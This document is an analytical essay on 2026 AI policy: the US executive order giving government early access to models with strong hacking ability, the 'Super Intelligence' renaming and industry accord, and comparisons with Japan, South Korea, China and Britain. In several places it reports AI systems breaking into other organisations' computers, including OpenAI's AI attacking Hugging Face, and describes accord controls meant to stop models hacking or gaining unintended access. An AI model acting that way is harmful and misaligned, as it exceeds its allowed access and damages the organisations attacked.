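While Illinois was writing binding rules for AI companies, the Trump administration preferred to ask for their cooperation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In September he told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and six companies signed a voluntary accord under the same name. These measures should not be mistaken for preparations for AGI, because the June order mainly responded to what AI could already do to computer networks, and the September renaming applied to existing AI a term that had meant something far more capable.

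### The order of June 2026

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find software flaws, verify them and coordinate repairs. The White House had launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE by 29 July, according to National Law Review.

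The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. For example, if a company plans to give a new model to several banks on 1 October so that they can look for flaws in their own systems, the government could start examining it on 1 September. The public might not get the model until much later.

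Biden's order of 2023 also gave the government an early look at new models, but it worked differently.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological models | Those that score high enough on a classified test of hacking ability |
| What developers do | Had to report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
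| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, deception and self-replication | Cyber-attacks |
| Earliest point at which it applies | When a company intends to train such a model | When there is a model to test |

The NSA's test measures what a particular model can do, so unlike a compute threshold, it does not rely on the assumption that larger training runs produce more dangerous models. Officials could support it without any opinion about how AI will develop.

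The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that some of the order's tasks resemble Biden's. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats like cyber-attacks. It warns that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. The order provided no new money.

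### Mythos as the trigger

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, saying it posed too great a threat to cybersecurity. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article by binarybreakaway (2026), traces the June order to that announcement. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, attributes the order more generally to the emergence of highly capable frontier models.

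The order does not name any model, so the link to Mythos is an inference by outsiders. The White House's fact sheet about the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes American dominance and Trump's record of removing regulations.

The inference is still a good one. The order's test covers hacking, which Mythos was best known for, and leaves out biological weapons, which had worried officials for years. The dates also fit. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, about a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's system did not attack Hugging Face until July, too late to have caused the order.

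The administration had also spent its first sixteen months resisting anything that might slow AI companies down, and Lewis Brisbois calls the order a notable departure from that record. Trump was president throughout, and the models' abilities had changed far more than the politics, so a demonstration of those abilities is the most likely reason for the change in policy.

By early July the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This went further than the June order would suggest, since the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The administration's willingness to compel a company when a particular model worried it is consistent with reacting to demonstrated dangers one at a time.

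How much officials had seen for themselves by May is less certain. When they wrote the first drafts, they may have been relying partly on Anthropic's claim that its own model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release, and a company can benefit from a reputation for building powerful models. The NSA's test is classified, so outsiders cannot compare its threshold with any model's score.

Industry influenced the details. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump abandoned a planned signing in May and that the version he eventually signed asks for a month of early access, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three-quarters of the time between releases, and a 30-day wait a quarter. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security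 Executive Order* (2026) quotes Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance. He called the shorter wait a minor win for the technology industry and for advocates such as David Sacks, but thought the order was otherwise much the same.

The cut is weak evidence of how soon any official expected AGI. An official who expected it soon might want more time to examine each model, or might fear that long delays would help China build it first.

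### A new official name for AI

Trump promoted the new name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and said that "superintelligence" sounded much better. He said many people believed AI could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. He also said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all".

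These remarks express great confidence in AI but contain no forecast of when it will match or exceed people. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council the next day that prosperity would come from countries that "adopt superintelligence". Kratsios was evidently talking about the AI already on sale, since a country can only adopt something that exists.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Its opening section, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces, comes close to announcing that superintelligence has begun to arrive. It says today's frontier systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". But the achievement it credits them with is that they "amplify human ingenuity", and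 a system can help people do better science without being a better scientist than they are.

For now, the order's term "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for goals set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and software that recommends films both meet this definition.

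The order has few practical effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. Agencies don't have to revise old documents. Trump signed another order the same day, for a government website where an AI chatbot will help people find federal services. Terminology and customer service would be strange subjects for the day's two orders if he thought AI was about to surpass people at almost everything.

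Critics regard the change as branding, and the evidence supports them. Croxton calls it an attempt to rebrand AI, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, compares it to Trump's earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake. AI was also unpopular, which may have given Trump a reason to rename it. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The new name has not caught on. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

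If Trump wanted to calm people, "superintelligence" was an odd choice of word, because people who fear AI had long used it for what they feared. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. Under the terminology Trump ordered the following week, a federal agency would also use that word for spam filters.

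The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a draft legal definition of "Super Intelligence". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, and Congress would then have to pass it. The order does not require anyone to publish the draft, and by early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had delivered it. On the day the draft was due, Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

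A definition could be better evidence of officials' beliefs than the name has been. If Kratsios proposed reserving the term for systems that outperform people, he would have to decide whether any exist, and the law would need another term for other AI systems. If he copied the old definition, he would confirm that only the name had changed.

### The accord and the task forces

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of protection that each company agreed to adopt:

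- controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The promise to stop models from hacking seems to be a response to recent events, since OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier that its own AI had attacked Hugging Face. A company that had suffered such an incident, or feared one, would want these controls even if it thought AI would never improve again. A weakness of the accord is that it has no penalty, so companies that break it answer only to one another and to public opinion. It suggests that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

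The accord had a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from leading companies in July and September 2023. It also suited an administration that did not want to regulate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Neither this argument nor the one in his Paris speech depended on when AGI might arrive.

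The companies had their own reasons to sign. Many already had internal safety teams. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make similar practices compulsory, and a voluntary agreement might persuade some legislators that the bill was unnecessary. But the agreement could also create legal trouble, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

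On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies and report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

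Trump may see AI mostly as a security problem, since he put an intelligence chief in charge of the review, but its other leaders deal with consumer protection, military technology and government hiring. Governments often commission a report when they have not decided what to do. Someone who believed that AGI would arrive by 2028 would have little need for four months of consultation about whether AI was risky, although they might see the review as the only step their colleagues would accept.

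The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is narrower. The department announced it on 5 November, based on a memo dated 13 October. National Law Review lists its main jobs as organising criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeping prosecutors from interfering with one another's work, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions. The memo covers people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal organisations and fraudsters, not systems that escape their makers' control. The task force also takes over the work of an AI task force that the department announced in January. The June order had already directed the attorney general to prioritise cases of AI-assisted hacking. The department would probably have wanted such a group whatever anyone thought about AGI.

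### Incidents, warnings and the midterm elections

Pressure on the administration increased between June and October. AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, AI companies' own leaders were warning about the dangers, and Trump's party was approaching the midterm elections.

The incidents best explain the accord's content, because the companies promised to prevent exactly what had gone wrong. They also changed the debate in Congress. Members of both parties later formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as a rapid-response body for when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Its purpose therefore covers accidents like those of the summer.

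The companies' warnings are harder to classify. If officials acted because company leaders told them that much more powerful AI was coming, then a forecast affected policy. Some executives had been raising the accord's concerns for weeks before they signed it. But Trump publicly rejected the warnings, and Hindustan Times reports that he first suggested the name "Super Intelligence" to allay industry leaders' concerns. On that account, the warnings helped cause the renaming because Trump wanted people to stop worrying about them.

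Electoral pressure explains why the administration wanted to be seen to act on AI while avoiding regulation. With 71 per cent of the public in favour of stricter limits, Trump had reason to announce something before the vote on 3 November. The accord came five weeks earlier. A pledge without penalties could reassure worried voters while placing little burden on an industry that Trump had promised not to "stifle".

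Voters do not seem to have been reassured. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because they fear higher electricity prices, so fewer than half may have been worried about AGI.

The election result came too late to influence most of these measures. The Justice Department announced its task force two days after the election, but the memo dates from three weeks earlier. Officials could still have expected a defeat when they planned the autumn announcements. They were probably not thinking much about the election when they drafted the June order in the spring, which is another reason to think Mythos mattered more in that case.

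### Did Mythos change officials' forecasts?

Officials may have wanted protection from Mythos itself, or it may have convinced them that AI was advancing faster than they had thought.

A hypothetical official puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20 per cent in March 2026. In April she hears about Mythos and judges that such a model was three times as likely to appear by then if AGI is near as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent. She would support the June order at either figure, because hackers might soon have access to similar models, so one can't tell from her support whether she changed her forecast.

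The order contains a few signs that officials expected further progress. It refers to AI capabilities that "evolve", and directs agencies to maintain their test as well as develop it. Early access to new models is also worth arranging only if companies will keep producing dangerous ones. But officials could expect next year's model to be better at hacking without expecting AGI.

One way to separate the two effects is to look for measures that officials would take only if their timelines had shortened. An example would be testing whether a model can take over the work of AI researchers. Biden's 2024 memorandum included a version of this question, but the June order and the accord's four commitments do not.

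Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November to require disclosure and audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her revision looks more like preparation for much more advanced AI than anything the White House did in 2026. But it could also be a response to current practice, because companies already use AI to help develop new models.

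Chip exports provide a harder test, because selling chips to China is much riskier if AGI is near. The administration did not reverse its policy after Mythos. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November. None had shipped by then, so officials who had become alarmed could still have withdrawn the licences. Officials instead kept permitting H200 sales to approved buyers into the autumn, while others were building defences against AI hackers. Unless worry about Huawei outweighed everything else, Mythos probably did little to make the people who decided chip policy expect AGI sooner.

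## Similar measures by governments that did not cite near-term AGI

AI companies and researchers told officials in Washington and London a great deal about AGI. Other governments took some of the same measures but gave other reasons. If a government founds an AI safety institute even though its officials do not expect AGI soon, then belief in near-term AGI is not necessary for founding one.

The main weakness of this comparison is that governments copy one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that societies with the same custom may have borrowed it. Suppose a government without the belief has a 5 per cent chance of founding an institute if institutes depend on the belief, and a 30 per cent chance if they do not. One such institute is then six times as likely if institutes do not depend on the belief. Four independent ones would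 be 6⁴, or about 1,300, times as likely, which Fairfield and Charman would treat as decisive. But if three of the four governments would have copied the fourth whether or not institutes depend on the belief, the ratio is still only six, and if the fourth had copied Britain, the ratio is close to one.

Copying can also spread a measure to governments whose officials don't believe AGI is near, even if nobody would have invented the measure without that belief. Officials who leave AGI out of an announcement may still expect it soon. Copies are most informative where they differ from the original, because a government that borrows a measure tends to keep the parts it wants for its own reasons.

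### Safety institutes after Bletchley

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Japan AI Safety Institute in December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit, according to the institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). It opened on 14 February 2024. The economy ministry (METI) explained in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) that it was responding to "growing international interests about the AI safety", and made no forecast of what AI would be able to do.

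Japan was partly imitating Britain, but it also had a diplomatic reason to found an institute, whatever it expected from AI, because it had led international talks on the subject. In May 2023 the G7, which Japan was chairing, agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks that produced the code of conduct the EU later drew on. A presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists both that process and the British summit as background to the institute's founding.

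The Japanese institute was also more modest than the British one. Its provisional tasks were to study standards and methods for evaluating safety and to work with its British and American counterparts, and they did not include testing unreleased models. The ministry placed it inside an agency that promotes information technology, whereas the British taskforce reported directly to the prime minister. Japan is therefore good evidence that a government will pay people to study AI testing without citing AGI, but much weaker evidence that a government would have built something like the British institute, with early access to models and a remit that included loss of control.

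Canada also set up an institute in the months after the British and American launches, and South Korea and Singapore introduced theirs at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. All four governments acted after the Bletchley summit, two of them at the follow-up summit in Seoul. Once several countries had institutes that worked together, any government that wanted to take part had a reason to create its own. This sequence fits very well with governments copying one another, but it is little evidence of what ministers in Ottawa or Singapore thought AI would become.

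### South Korea's compute threshold

Besides founding an institute, South Korea passed a law regulating AI. Its National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with support from both main parties, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It regulates AI in high-impact uses, requires transparency about generative AI, and sets safety requirements for "high-performance" AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes South Korea as the first country to put safety requirements for frontier AI into law. The EU, a bloc of countries, had started applying its own almost six months earlier.

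According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of high-performance AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life.

The Act left the threshold to a decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that officials considered advances in AI and foreign rules, including the American figure of 10²⁶. It also notes the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶. Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty almost ten months earlier, so South Korea was borrowing a number that the American government no longer used.

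The ministry's choice of the higher figure fits its stated aims. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under the EU's strictest duties but not under South Korea's. The ministry said it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating", and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the decree as a step towards making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Neither mentioned AGI in the announcement. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* quotes a Korea Herald report in which officials referred to risks from "increasingly powerful AI technologies". That was the closest they came to a forecast, and it does not imply that they expected AGI soon.

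The penalties are also small. A company that ignores the minister's order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The ministry also planned to impose no fines for at least a year. Officials who thought a catastrophe might be three years away would probably have wanted stronger penalties, although a ministry trying to help its own industry might have kept them low even if it believed this.

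South Korea's Act is evidence against treating a compute threshold as a sign of belief in near-term AGI. A ministry can adopt a threshold because it is familiar and foreign companies already know how to calculate compute. But the Act is not an independent case, since IAPP reports that its concepts came partly from international discussions, including the EU's AI Act. Without that influence, South Korean legislators might have regulated only uses such as hiring and medical care, as the European Commission proposed in 2021.

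### China's AI programmes

China's AI+ Initiative, which does not mention AGI, is less likely to have been copied from abroad, because it resembles an earlier Chinese programme. Transformer compares it to Internet+, a 2015 plan to bring the internet into existing industries. AI+ does the same with AI, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change.

China's main economic planning agency made a similar argument in the People's Daily, comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three took decades to spread through the economy, and no country won a permanent advantage by having one first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Many forecasts of AGI are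 equally short, but the Party's goals do not require AI to match human abilities.

The promise in the 15th Five-Year Plan to explore paths towards general AI is harder to interpret, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. 通用 means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence".

The difference is large, because a chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code is general-purpose even if it does each job worse than a professional. The EU's AI Act regulates many such models, and a Chinese translator could use the same phrase for them. The plan may mean that China should look for a way to match human intelligence, or only that it should develop more versatile models. A translator who writes "AGI" chooses the first reading. On either reading, the verb "explore" makes the sentence a weak commitment.

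Chinese officials had heard of AGI in the stronger sense. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will become AGI and thinks true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An official persuaded by Zhu would have less reason to concentrate the country's chips on one very large model, even if he wanted AGI. Published plans also show only part of what a secretive government thinks, and a Chinese official who expected AGI soon might not want the American officials who write export controls to know.

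South Korea also has a state-backed programme. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, describes AI as a means to economic growth and better lives. The committee cites the American and Chinese plans of July 2025 as background, so it was watching its competitors. One of its twelve priorities is to get ahead in next-generation AI, which could include work on AGI. But the committee's general case for the programme, like the case for the Genesis Mission, would still hold if AGI were forty years away.

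### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

In Britain, by contrast, ministers have voiced belief in near-term AGI but have not passed rules for frontier models. This suggests that such belief is not enough to produce those rules.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then said ministers would "shortly" consult on their proposals. More than a year later they had not done so, as a parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*.

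Ministers became vaguer in 2026. Asked in January about progress on the bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation" before future sessions of Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in May he told the House of Commons the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". That phrase suggests rules for organisations that use AI, such as banks or hospitals, whereas a frontier bill would regulate the companies that build it.

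The UK government's 7 September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbencher's proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though they were considering narrower measures on national security.

Ministers began to speak more dramatically a month later. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than any Sunak made when he announced the safety institute. But Narayan may not have meant that AI was about to surpass people. He may have picked up the phrase from Trump, who had made "Super Intelligence" the American government's name for AI two weeks earlier. Narayan also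 mentioned "extraordinary predictions" by AI companies and their staff, which he promised to take seriously but did not endorse.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more specific at the end of November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected and could be approaching a "tipping point", after which it would improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributed this view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. Burnham did not say that AGI would probably arrive within ten years, and "could be approaching" may mean only that he thought it possible. Still, few heads of government have come closer to publicly stating a belief in near-term AGI.

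He responded with a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered to evaluate their models. His office promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention one on frontier AI.

The cyber bill may nevertheless give the government some power over developers. On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment on AI incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, argues that the amendment would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere, require them to test models and punish those that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example,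 an energy company used the developer's model.

A week before that amendment, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, which quotes her, also reports that AI agents had broken into outside systems before those plans. Those attacks could explain the amendment without any forecast of AGI.

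Britain is therefore only a partial case of belief without action. Ministers left the frontier bill stalled for two years before they began talking about superintelligence and self-improving AI. The change in language did not quickly revive the bill, for several likely reasons. When asked about AI legislation in July, a minister told the House of Lords about a bill to make regulation support economic growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain also depends on foreign models. Smith cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Even the safety institute had temporarily lost access to some models when the Trump administration blocked testing by foreign bodies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

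Narayan gave a more principled reason for not relying on new laws alone. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors in 1833. By this reasoning, Britain should build expertise along with any new powers. That is sensible unless the tipping point is close, in which case it is risky. Ministers may also disagree. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

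### Measures without a close counterpart

Governments that gave reasons other than near-term AGI have also founded safety institutes, adopted a compute threshold and run large national AI programmes. None of these measures reliably shows that officials expect AGI soon, although the British institute's early focus on loss of control is harder to find elsewhere.

The American diffusion rule is more unusual. Neither South Korea's Act nor China's AI+ has anything like its limits on friendly countries or its controls on model weights. A belief like Buchanan's could therefore be part of the explanation for the rule.

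The lack of a similar rule elsewhere cannot establish that belief in near-term AGI caused the American one, because few other governments could have issued such a rule. American companies design the leading AI chips and hold the weights of many of the best models. South Korea could not have rationed Nvidia's chips even if its cabinet had expected AGI by 2028. China could restrict exports of rare earths because it dominates their supply. Ordinary rivalry is enough to explain those controls, but unlike the American rule, they did not limit where the country's own companies could build data centres.
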